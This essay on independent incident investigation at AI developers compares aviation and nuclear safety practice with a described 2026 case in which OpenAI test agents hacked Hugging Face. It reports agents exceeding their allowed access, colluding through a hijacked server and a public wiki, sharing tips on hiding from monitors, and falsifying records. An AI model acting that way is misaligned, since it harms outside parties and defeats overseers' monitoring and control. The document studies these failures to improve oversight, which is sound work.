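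Incident responders want to get the system running again, which can cut an investigation short. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, the company had taken a compromised internal server offline on 5 July and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. By then the responders had blocked the weaknesses they knew about, but their leaders had not yet realised that agents had been using the server to communicate.

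They did preserve the server's storage, so a quick response doesn't have to destroy the evidence. But an investigator needs to be there from the first hours, with the authority to have a machine copied before anyone wipes it.

### How states investigate air accidents

Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, investigators work to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, as they do under the EU regulation on air accidents. The annex requires the investigating authority to be independent and to have unrestricted control over how it investigates. It also limits the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for purposes other than the investigation, although a state can release them if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations.

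The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) started work in 1967 inside the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control. An investigator might have to conclude that another part of her own department had approved an unsafe aircraft. Congress took the board out of the department in the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, reasoning that a body which may have to criticise other agencies must be completely separate from them. An AI developer that lets its safety assessors investigate incidents has a similar problem, because they may have to criticise their own assessments.

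The NTSB has no power to make rules or punish anyone. It recommends changes, and the regulator can decline to make them. It also relies on the industry for technical knowledge. Under its "party system", airlines and manufacturers lend specialists to an investigation, but the board leads it and writes the conclusions. The board does not accept lawyers or insurers as party representatives, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages.

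Some people want a similar body for AI. In September 2026, two writers from the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies, Common Dreams reported. MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a letter in which a coalition asked the government to open an independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. Until such a body exists, most investigations will depend on what the developer sets up or allows.

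### An investigator on the company's payroll

A developer that employs its own investigator can copy parts of the aviation model. It can keep her out of assessments, audits and release decisions, and let her choose which questions to ask. It can promise not to discipline staff on the basis of what they tell her. If an engineer may have deliberately switched off a safeguard, other people can run a disciplinary inquiry with evidence they gather themselves. The investigator can report to the board, and the managers whose decisions she examines can comment on her draft but not change it.

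An investigator appointed by the board has no legal power to make anyone give evidence, so a determined executive can obstruct her unless the board intervenes. She can't promise witnesses that no court will see their statements. She will also find it hard to investigate the directors who appointed her.

How much this matters depends on the incident. An employee with these protections could probably explain the broken test harness as well as any outsider. She would be much less credible deciding whether the chief executive had ignored a warning, or whether the company had harmed someone who might sue it. The lead investigator for incidents like these should come from outside the company.

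### The evidence that investigators need

Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep records that help investigators distinguish three kinds of cause: system factors (how the developer built and trained the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information in a particular use) and cognitive errors (failures in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does). Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of an incident and arise from the other two.

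The intrusion at Hugging Face had causes of all three kinds. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents. The evaluation included tasks that could not be solved by permitted means, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the model's full abilities. Many agents then joined the attack even though they had recognised in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their task.

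To examine causes like these, an investigator needs both a log of the model's actions and its reasoning traces, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that training can make these traces misleading, because a model penalised for reasoning about cheating may keep cheating but leave it out of the trace. The investigator therefore also needs to know how the developer trained the model, but training records can be hard to interpret even for the people who made them. When an update made one of OpenAI's models excessively flattering in 2025, the company suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had together caused the problem.

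The framework draws partly on a scheme for classifying aviation accidents, which has four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that led to them, unsafe supervision and organisational influences. Its three categories for AI agents concentrate on the agent, its design and its surroundings. An investigator who used only these could explain why agents attacked Hugging Face without asking why OpenAI took until 20 July to find out. To cover that delay, she would have to add categories for supervision and organisation.

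METR proposed its own method in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log every incident in which an agent misbehaves, and to investigate the worst in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them. Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for root causes in the model's training, and judge whether the developer's planned changes would remove them.

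For this, METR wants investigators to be able to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour;
- read complete transcripts, or have access to the environments in which the agents worked;
- interview staff;
- search the training data to find out how often similar behaviour occurred there.

In the most thorough investigations, investigators would also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. All of this requires the developer to have kept the relevant checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

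### The METR and Redwood review

OpenAI soon gave METR a chance to try a narrower investigation. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and one from Redwood reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They expected to spend two days on its premises but returned twice and spent six days there in total. They published their report on 26 August.

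The agreement limited the investigators to seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. It also set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts the investigators saw dated from 7 July or later.

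Their access was excellent for some kinds of evidence and poor for others:

| Evidence | What it could show | What METR and Redwood had |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with reasoning traces | What agents did and how they reasoned | About 1,300, which OpenAI said were unredacted |
| Messages between agents | How agents worked together | More than 70,000 messages and files |
| The main model | Whether the behaviour would recur under other conditions | No access |
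| Training history | How the behaviour arose | Outside the agreed questions |
| Infrastructure data | Whether other records were complete and genuine | No direct access, but they could request datasets |
| Staff | How the company understood events and built the datasets | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Safeguards and OpenAI's response | Why the company failed to stop the incident | Outside the agreed questions |

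The investigators could not run the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible way to contain and preserve the model, but it prevented the experiments that METR's method requires. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping a sealed copy that investigators can run in a secure setting.

METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from reasoning traces. The investigators wrote that, except where they said so, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings, but admitted that they had considered whether a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected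 some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. An investigator that takes no payment from a company can therefore still depend on its goodwill.

Despite these limits, the review changed the public account of the incident. News reports had said the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could get it to accept those answers. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, although the examples the investigators found were small and easy to spot.

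The repeat visits led the investigators to revise their report substantially. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, more or less overlapping, chosen by a simpler and broader search. OpenAI deserves credit for agreeing, but the terms allowed it to refuse. An investigator with authority like the NTSB's would not have needed an invitation to return.

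The three investigators also had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that the analysis agents had lied.

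The largest gap in the review was that the investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned changes were adequate. They examined what the agents did, but a complete incident investigation would also have to examine why the company had failed to prevent it or notice it sooner.

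One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, blamed OpenAI for setting restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access the NTSB has and to control what it published. This is one reader's opinion, but the terms support the complaint about scope.

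Anthropic later agreed to wider terms for an investigation by METR. It had found that its models broke into three companies' systems during tests, then found a fourth incident in test sessions that its first review had missed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* reports that METR would have eight weeks to investigate, with an option to extend. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic employees could share confidential information with it.

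A separate METR study of the pace of Anthropic's research, published in November 2026, suggests that outsiders working on such terms can contradict the company. METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates.

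### OpenAI's own inquiry

OpenAI ran its own inquiry at the same time. In July it said it was working with external advisers under the oversight of its board's Safety and Security Committee (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). Its technical report covers a longer period than the METR and Redwood review, from the first signs of unexpected behaviour in the spring to the containment work in late July. METR did not see this report before publication, and the agreement did not include checking its claims.

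OpenAI also put the inquiry and the planned changes through its normal safety governance. This includes the Safety Advisory Group, senior staff who assess models' capabilities and whether safeguards are adequate. If the group had earlier accepted the safeguards that failed, it would have been reviewing its own judgement. The board committee is further from that work, but it needs a source of information other than the people it oversees.

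The technical report acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It promises clearer rules on who can stop an evaluation, and says that OpenAI is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. But it concentrates on technical lessons, and the outside investigators had agreed not to examine OpenAI's response, so neither report gives a full account of the organisational causes. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the exact instructions it gave the agents. Rep. Casar's office had asked OpenAI for its logs, and called the company's reply "insufficient" because it still had not released them.

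### What legal privilege does to learning

OpenAI worked with outside lawyers and with experts "retained to assist counsel", including the security company CrowdStrike. Companies often hire experts this way so that they can claim legal privilege over the experts' work and withhold it from a court or an opponent in a lawsuit. The wording does not prove that OpenAI has claimed privilege. In the United States, privilege can protect confidential communications with a lawyer about legal advice, and a related rule can protect documents that people prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a log by sending it to its lawyer, and a court can still ask an engineer what she saw.

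Legal privilege can help a company learn from incidents. Executives who fear a lawsuit may refuse to let anyone write down what went wrong, and privilege gives them a safer way to commission a frank analysis. Staff may also speak more openly to a lawyer, although the lawyer represents the company, which can later disclose what the staff said.

Legal privilege is easiest to defend when few people see the document, so lawyers may advise against circulating the findings, or ask the experts to report orally and leave out recommendations. This makes it harder for the lessons to reach every team that could repeat the mistake. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, although the firm had prepared it for the bank's lawyers. The court reasoned that the bank would have needed a similar report for business reasons anyway.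 Rulings like this give lawyers a reason to keep investigations done for legal purposes separate from ordinary safety work.

Annex 13 protects witness statements, but investigators are expected to publish their conclusions. Legal privilege can keep both secret, and the company under investigation decides whether to disclose them.

A developer can reduce the damage by running two inquiries. Its lawyers would look into liability, and a separate investigator would establish causes and write a report for staff, assuming that a court might read it. The company would give up some legal protection. OpenAI evidently gave up some of this protection when it published 37 pages on the incident, including a detailed timeline. Outsiders cannot tell whether those pages included the experts' most useful conclusions.

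### Knowledge, speed and the number of incidents

A separate investigator may not know the system well enough. In the METR and Redwood review, for example, the investigators needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the datasets were made, and they misunderstood a recurring term in the agents' messages until their third visit. Yet they corrected the public account of why the attack happened. Outsiders need help from insiders, but that does not require insiders to lead the investigation or write its conclusions.

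Assessors also need the findings quickly. OpenAI stopped the evaluations involved on 20 July, five weeks before either report came out, and someone had to decide in the meantime which other work was safe to continue. Investigators can give assessors facts as they confirm them and publish their conclusions later. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI two earlier versions of their report. Annex 13 also lets investigators recommend urgent action before they finish. Assessors should use what they receive to judge current risks, and leave the investigators to decide what caused the incident.

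The hardest objection for a small developer to answer is that serious incidents may be too rare to justify a permanent team. Across the industry, they are not very rare. The Decoder reports that METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 used information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to document 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Few were probably as serious as the attack on Hugging Face, but a team could learn from the lesser ones between major investigations. A company with only a few incidents could train one lead investigator, who does other work most of the time, and keep a list of people who can help when needed.

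### An independent lead with seconded specialists

A company can have an independent lead investigator work with specialists from its own teams, much as the NTSB works with specialists from airlines and manufacturers. The lead takes no part in assessment, audit or response, and reports to the board. The company appoints her before any incident, because executives who choose an investigator afterwards may choose someone they expect to be lenient. She decides the scope of each investigation, can order people to preserve evidence, and writes the conclusions.

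The investigator borrows specialists from teams that were not involved in the incident. While they work for her, their usual managers cannot set their tasks or judge their performance. People who built or approved the failed system give evidence and explain how it works, but they do not help write the findings. If they disagree with the draft, she records their objections in the report.

In the harness case, the engineer who wrote the update would show the investigator how the software handles long results. A specialist from another team would test the engineer's explanation, and the lead would decide whether the root cause was the limit itself, the missing check or the pressure to release on time. The specialists will return to colleagues who may resent what they found, so the lead should take responsibility for the conclusions under her own name.

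OpenAI ran the main inquiry into the Hugging Face intrusion itself, while outside specialists worked on questions they had agreed with the company. An independent lead could have used the same researchers, transcripts and computing resources, and also asked why the people who saw the earlier warnings had not stopped the tests.

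## How lessons from incidents reach other units

Lesson dissemination means getting an investigation's findings to every unit that could repeat the failure, and checking that those units act on them. Without it, the failure can recur even if the investigator found the right cause. In the harness case, several teams may be using the same faulty software, and if only the team that had the incident repairs its copy, the others will go on trusting false scores.

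Sharing lessons with other units matters most after a precursor, an earlier and less harmful event with the same causes as a later serious one. A company can learn from a precursor before anything very bad has happened, but for the same reason it can easily ignore one.

### The steps from one event to every exposed unit

1. **Notice.** Somebody sees that something is wrong and reports it. In the harness case, this was an outside researcher.
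2. **Classify.** Somebody decides how serious the event is and what kind of event it is. This often determines who hears about it.
3. **Investigate.** The investigator establishes what happened and why.
4. **Recommend.** She proposes changes specific enough for someone to check, such as running a model of known ability through the harness after every update.
5. **Assign an owner.** One named manager, with the authority and money to make the change, accepts a deadline.
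6. **Tell every exposed unit.** A unit is exposed if it relies on the same software, method or assumption, even if its own work looks quite different.
7. **Verify.** Somebody other than the owner checks that the change works. For the harness, she could feed it a very long result and see whether the whole text reaches the model.

A company doesn't have to finish one step before it starts the next, and it should send a first warning long before the investigation ends. The NRC did not yet know the specific causes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant when it sent other plants a bulletin, *Nuclear Incident at Three Mile Island* (1979), four days afterward. The bulletin described the event and asked the plants to take certain actions.

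### Where separation adds a handover

Separating these jobs creates handovers that aren't needed when one engineer does them all. Responders have to pass what they know to an investigator, who passes recommendations to managers, who tell auditors what they have changed. At each handover, the sender may leave out whatever seems too obvious to mention, and the receiver may not see why the matter is urgent or may think it is somebody else's responsibility.

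Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off between independent investigation and extra handovers. Suppose each of the seven steps succeeds 95 per cent of the time, except investigation, which succeeds only 75 per cent of the time when staff investigate their own work. If the steps fail independently of each other, about 55 per cent of lessons get all the way through. Now suppose an independent investigator succeeds 95 per cent of the time. If appointing her adds two handovers that are each 95 per cent reliable, the share rises to 63 per cent. If it adds five, the share is 54 per cent, and the company gains nothing from her independence.

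A company that separates its safety functions also has to manage the handovers between them. A well-known failure to do so happened at a company that designed nuclear reactors.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio lost the flow of water that carries heat away from its reactor system. Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor, recalls in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* that the pressure rose until a relief valve opened, and that the valve stayed open after the pressure dropped, so the reactor kept losing coolant. One gauge seemed to show plenty of water, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent of full power, and it was not damaged.

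Babcock & Wilcox (B&W) had designed the Davis-Besse reactor and supplied similar ones to other plants, including Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Some of its engineers saw that operators elsewhere could make the same mistake at full power. According to Devanney's *A Little Background*, Joe Kelly in B&W's Engineering department sent round a polite memo on 1 November 1977 suggesting that the company should perhaps warn its customers. But another department, Nuclear Services, was responsible for operator training and procedures. A member of that department replied that the Davis-Besse operators had done the right thing, because the outcome had been good.

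In February 1978 Engineering tried again with a much stronger memo from Bert Dunn, who headed work on emergency core cooling. Nuclear Services was concerned that running the pumps for longer might damage the plant. In August its manager, Don Hallman, asked a third department to settle the question, but it was still unresolved the following March.

Engineering understood the danger but did not write the instructions, and the department that wrote them had a technical objection. No one person was responsible for deciding between the two by a certain date. Devanney, a commentator with strong opinions, sees a turf war in this, but the same events could have happened without one.

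On 28 March 1979, one of the reactors at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater, and a relief valve again stuck open. The operators cut back the emergency pumps, as their counterparts at Davis-Besse had done. This time, with the reactor at nearly full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

Newspapers soon reported that B&W's internal analyses might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, or made it much less serious, if the company had passed them on in time. An NRC memo, *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, discusses those reports. The claim is plausible, but B&W's warning could also have been delayed or overlooked within the plant. Analysts with no nuclear background screened reports from other plants, and nobody had told them how to choose the important ones. Summaries sometimes took months to reach the right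 person, and the training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience.

Three Mile Island even had its own precursor. A relief valve had stuck open there about a year before the accident, and the company responded by adding a light to the control room. The light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, so it misled the operators on the day of the accident. The company had found a cause and made a change, but nobody had checked that the light would show operators what they needed to know.

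The valve had also been misclassified. The plant's quality assurance programme covered only "safety-related" equipment, and the valve was not in that category.

A regulation already required suppliers to have procedures for evaluating defects or for informing the customer, and the NRC cited B&W under it in April 1980 (NRC, *Notice of Noncompliance*, 1980). The regulation did not make any particular manager at B&W responsible for settling the argument between Engineering and Nuclear Services.

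After the accident, the American nuclear companies built a system for sharing such lessons. In late 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose staff screen event reports from all the plants, pick out the significant ones and send every plant recommendations. When INPO's evaluators visit a plant, they check whether it has acted on the recommendations. The NRC required each plant to name the people responsible for reviewing other plants' experience, to audit the arrangement periodically, and to avoid overloading operators with unimportant reports. Together, these measures cover most of the steps that had failed.

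Circulated warnings have not always been enough. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, although the industry and the NRC had been circulating warnings about such corrosion since the 1980s. The plant had received the warnings, but its inspections and cleaning were too poor for it to act on them properly.

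### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI also had precursors before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents had turned an internal server meant to supply them with software packages into a message board. OpenAI's technical report and its blog post of the same day give the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not | The significance does not reach the leaders who handle the July incident |
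| 27 June | An alert about unusual network activity leads responders to a hacking evaluation whose agents are using the message board | On-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of the server | They take it offline, save its storage and start to block the weaknesses they know about |
| 6 July | OpenAI reports a flaw in the server's software to the company that makes it | |
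| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents build a new message board and reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a breach | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19–20 July | A further alert starts an investigation, which connects the agents to the breach | OpenAI stops the evaluations and tells Hugging Face |

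The lesson about software spread fastest. OpenAI told an outside company about the flaw within a day or so of finding the damage. OpenAI had learned the lesson about behaviour about six weeks earlier but, by its own account, that lesson had still not reached the leaders responsible for detection and response.

This affected what the responders repaired. They removed the exposed credentials, closed the known routes and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. That might have been a reasonable repair for a break-in by one agent. But these agents had learned to look for each other, and they found a new way to do so the day after the evaluations resumed.

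The lesson from late May was relevant to several units. The earliest messages came from training runs, so the training teams needed to know that agents were practising this behaviour. The evaluation teams needed to know because they would soon run similar agents without the usual safeguards. OpenAI had systems that monitored a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the evaluations in this incident.

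The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. The model behind most of the attack trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access were available. OpenAI later searched the records of one training run that contributed to the model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Stopping the runs in late May might have removed some of the behaviour as well as the opportunity for it, though no one has tested this.

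OpenAI's blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is harsher about the delay than the technical report. It says early signals "should have", rather than "could have", triggered an earlier response, and that weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings contributed to the incident.

### The German wiki

A second group of OpenAI's agents had meanwhile been using a public website in much the same way. The site, DseWiki, is a largely dormant German-language wiki for programmers that anyone can edit. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers from a group called Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, which had spent about two months there exchanging tips on how to cheat, hack and hide from human monitors. About half the account names referred to OpenAI. When moderators began to delete the pages in June,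 one agent posted directions to a backup page.

The public learned of this from Reuters in September. La Nación's *Agentes de IA de OpenAI secuestraron un sitio web alemán*, a Spanish version of the Reuters report, says that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it secret while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four people told Reuters that some researchers wanted a wider inquiry into such behaviour but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers. Nolan reports that unnamed employees spoke of pressure from executives to keep quiet. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* reports that OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

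These accounts are anonymous, and the company partly disputes them. The most important date is also missing, because OpenAI's public statement did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity. The Nightingale researchers found that the activity stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the wiki, and they inferred that staff had discovered the agents and shut them down. If that happened before 11 July, OpenAI knew of another precursor before the breach. If staff found out only in August, the episode is more relevant to disclosure than to missed warnings.

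OpenAI gave two reasons for saying nothing about the wiki activity. It told Reuters that the activity had no connection with Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that incident. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI also said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

The first reason is fair if an incident report is only an account of one chain of events. But the two cases had similar causes, which is what matters for learning. In both, agents that were meant to work separately had found a shared place to write and used it to help each other cheat. The second reason resembles the decision to leave the relief valve out of the "safety-related" category. When an event falls outside a category, that category's procedures don't apply to it, however much people could learn from it.

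A company can warn its own teams about an incident without telling the public. But staff who believe that executives want it kept quiet will probably also be careful about whom they tell inside the company.

### Why the warnings did not stop the evaluations

One possible explanation is that OpenAI's alignment staff, who study whether models do what people intend, worked too far apart from its security staff. A security engineer who looked at the server on 5 July would have seen stolen credentials and an outage, while an alignment researcher might have seen agents co-operating against instructions. OpenAI's report partly supports this explanation, saying that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories and that recognising it can take several kinds of specialist. However, the report does not name the team that saw the message board in May, so outsiders cannot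 tell which teams the information failed to pass between.

The events of 27 June do not fit this explanation well. The on-call responders traced that alert to agents using the server as a message board, but eight days later the leaders of the response still did not know that the board existed. The information had therefore also failed to reach the people above the responders, and moving alignment researchers closer to security engineers would not have fixed that.

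Another possible explanation is that nobody independent had the authority to stop a run, but the published record contains no sign that anyone asked for a halt and was refused. The Columbia board and the Navy both took safety decisions away from managers with deadlines, and a responder might likewise feel unable to insist on a halt when an evaluation team wants its results. On 27 June, however, the on-call staff themselves advised that a halt was unnecessary, so greater authority would have made no difference unless they had also judged the event differently. It might have mattered more on 7 July, when somebody allowed the evaluations to restart. OpenAI has not said who that was or what they knew.

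The third possibility is that OpenAI had no rule that automatically classed an event of this kind as serious. This best fits what happened on 27 June. Without a rule, the on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether agents writing to each other on a server was alarming or just odd. OpenAI was used to models cheating. Its report describes cheating as a common problem in training and evaluation, and most cases involve nothing worse than looking up an answer online. People who see a lot of harmless cheating may well assume the next case is harmless too, as NASA's managers did with foam. Staffing may also have mattered, since 27 June was a Saturday and 5 July was the Sunday of a holiday weekend, but OpenAI does not mention it.

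Some outsiders think the failure was simpler. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring, such as the monitoring OpenAI routinely applies to its public products, would have caught the agents. OpenAI largely agrees, saying its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Better monitoring would reduce the need for one team to hear from another. But a monitoring tool did raise an alert on 27 June, and a person decided it did not justify stopping, so someone might have made the same decision about an alert from a better tool.

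The lack of a severity rule seems to best explain the decision of 27 June, and a failed handover seems to best explain the restart on 7 July. This judgement is based on the company's own documents, since METR and Redwood did not examine the company's response. Interviews with the on-call staff could easily change it.

### OpenAI's new escalation protocol

OpenAI's remedy is to centralise its response. It is adding a protocol for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or limits, to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The technical report describes four parts:

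- Severity levels will state which behaviours staff must escalate and what response each level requires. The examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised co-ordination between agents.
- An escalation procedure will cover both automatic alerts and reports from employees.
- The plan will specify more exactly which teams have to take part in a response.
- Decision rights will establish who can pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders and approve a restart.

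OpenAI has also connected its monitoring system to a pager. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after the system detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody answers the page.

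The pause rule reverses the burden of proof that NASA's engineers faced during Columbia's flight, because staff have to show that an alert is false before an experiment can continue. On 27 June the responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so if the alert counted as one of the most severe, they should have paused the evaluation under this rule.

That condition is a weakness, because OpenAI wrote the new triggers after an incident in which agents co-ordinated through a server, so they describe agents that co-ordinate. The next precursor may look different. A severity scale therefore needs a level for events that nobody understands, with a pause until somebody does. It also needs a limit on false alarms, because staff who constantly see dozens of alarms will stop reading them. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, one shift supervisor had never seen fewer than 52 alarms lit in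 the control room.

The protocol would have helped less on 7 July. Naming the person who can approve a restart is an improvement, but that person would also have needed to know about the sightings in May and June. OSHA requires each hazard analysis to include a search for earlier incidents. An AI developer could require a similar search before any restart, covering every team's reports about the same model, server or type of test.

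As OpenAI describes it, the protocol is strongest on the early steps of noticing, classifying and stopping. OpenAI says much less about how it will tell every exposed team what it has learned, or check that they have changed their practice. It does promise regular automatic tests of whether security controls still work, but these would verify a change to a firewall, not a change to how an evaluation team designs its tasks. Task design matters here because the evaluation's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

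### Central response and independent investigation

In September 2026 OpenAI added a procedure for reporting model misalignment to the public, set out in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It had previously published findings in what it called an "ad hoc" way, often waiting until it could report several cases together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Now any employee can flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI sets no fixed time for larger investigations and says the Hugging Face breach would have required one.

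These timetables are for publication, and internal warnings have to be sent much faster. A warning sent twelve business days after the 27 June alert would have arrived after the breach.

The framework came with six reports of earlier cases, some of which look like precursors. In April 2026, for example, about a month before the first message on the server, a group of agents instructed to use only local files had trouble sharing them, so one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, which describes the case, researchers report to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation.

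Central response could conflict with independent investigation here. A developer needs one group that can stop a run, contain the damage and warn other teams at once, and none of those tasks requires an independent investigator. But if the same leaders also decide which cases deserve an investigation, they may be deciding whether anyone examines safeguards that they approved. Even acting in good faith, they could close too many cases, and an investigator with every protection described earlier would not see the cases they closed.

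The two can coexist if the response team does not control what the investigator sees. Events above a set severity could go to her automatically. She could also receive a copy of every flag, including those the leaders have closed, and open cases herself. If reports of resistance to a wider inquiry at OpenAI are accurate, she would also need the right to widen a case. Each quarter, auditors could reopen a random sample of closed alerts and check whether the reasons for closing them were good. The sample should include alerts like the one of 27 June, which ended with advice to carry on.

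Each function also has its own role in spreading lessons, which the others should not take over. The investigator recommends changes but does not carry them out, because she may later have to investigate whether they failed. The managers of the exposed teams are responsible for the changes. Assessors add the new failure to the questions they ask about the next model, and auditors verify that the changes work. The response team is well placed to track who has been warned and who has answered, since it already deals with all the teams.

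Warnings can also stop at a central team. B&W sent advice to its customers' operators through a single department, and Kelly's memo got no further. He was able to flag his concern, as OpenAI's employees now can, but that didn't get it to the operators. Staff also need a second route, perhaps directly to the investigator, for a flag that the central team has rejected or left unanswered for more than a few days.

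## What AI developers have set up and what the rules require

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff a second route for an unresolved safety concern. They can take it to the Compliance team or use an anonymous line that Compliance manages. Compliance discusses the concern with people who know the subject. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

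OpenAI's process is meant to establish whether the right people made a decision and had enough information. OpenAI says it is "not considered a formal investigation". An engineer who suspected a broken test harness could use the process to have the release decision reviewed, but nobody would have to find out how the company came to trust the score it produced.

OpenAI investigates reports of misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, more fully than safety concerns. It first confirms that there is no conflict of interest, then an investigator gathers documents and interviews those involved. Deliberate breaches of the company's AI safety policies count as misconduct. But if a team fails by mistake to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, that counts as a safety concern, for which the policy describes no conflict check. Most safety failures are probably honest mistakes,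 which the fuller procedure does not cover.

### How OpenAI divides the work

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the company's wider arrangements. OpenAI wrote it to meet Californian and EU rules on frontier models, and it overlaps with the Preparedness Framework. In September the company added its scheme for reporting misalignment. Together with the policy on raising concerns, these documents assign the work as follows:

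| Job | Who does it | To whom they report | Document (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess a model's risks | Teams not named, with recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group | Not stated | Governance framework, May |
| Check that staff follow the framework | Legal and compliance reviewers | Not stated | Governance framework, May |
| Audit security controls | Internal and outside assessors | Not stated | Governance framework, May |
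| Investigate safety incidents | Incident response teams | Not stated | Governance framework, May |
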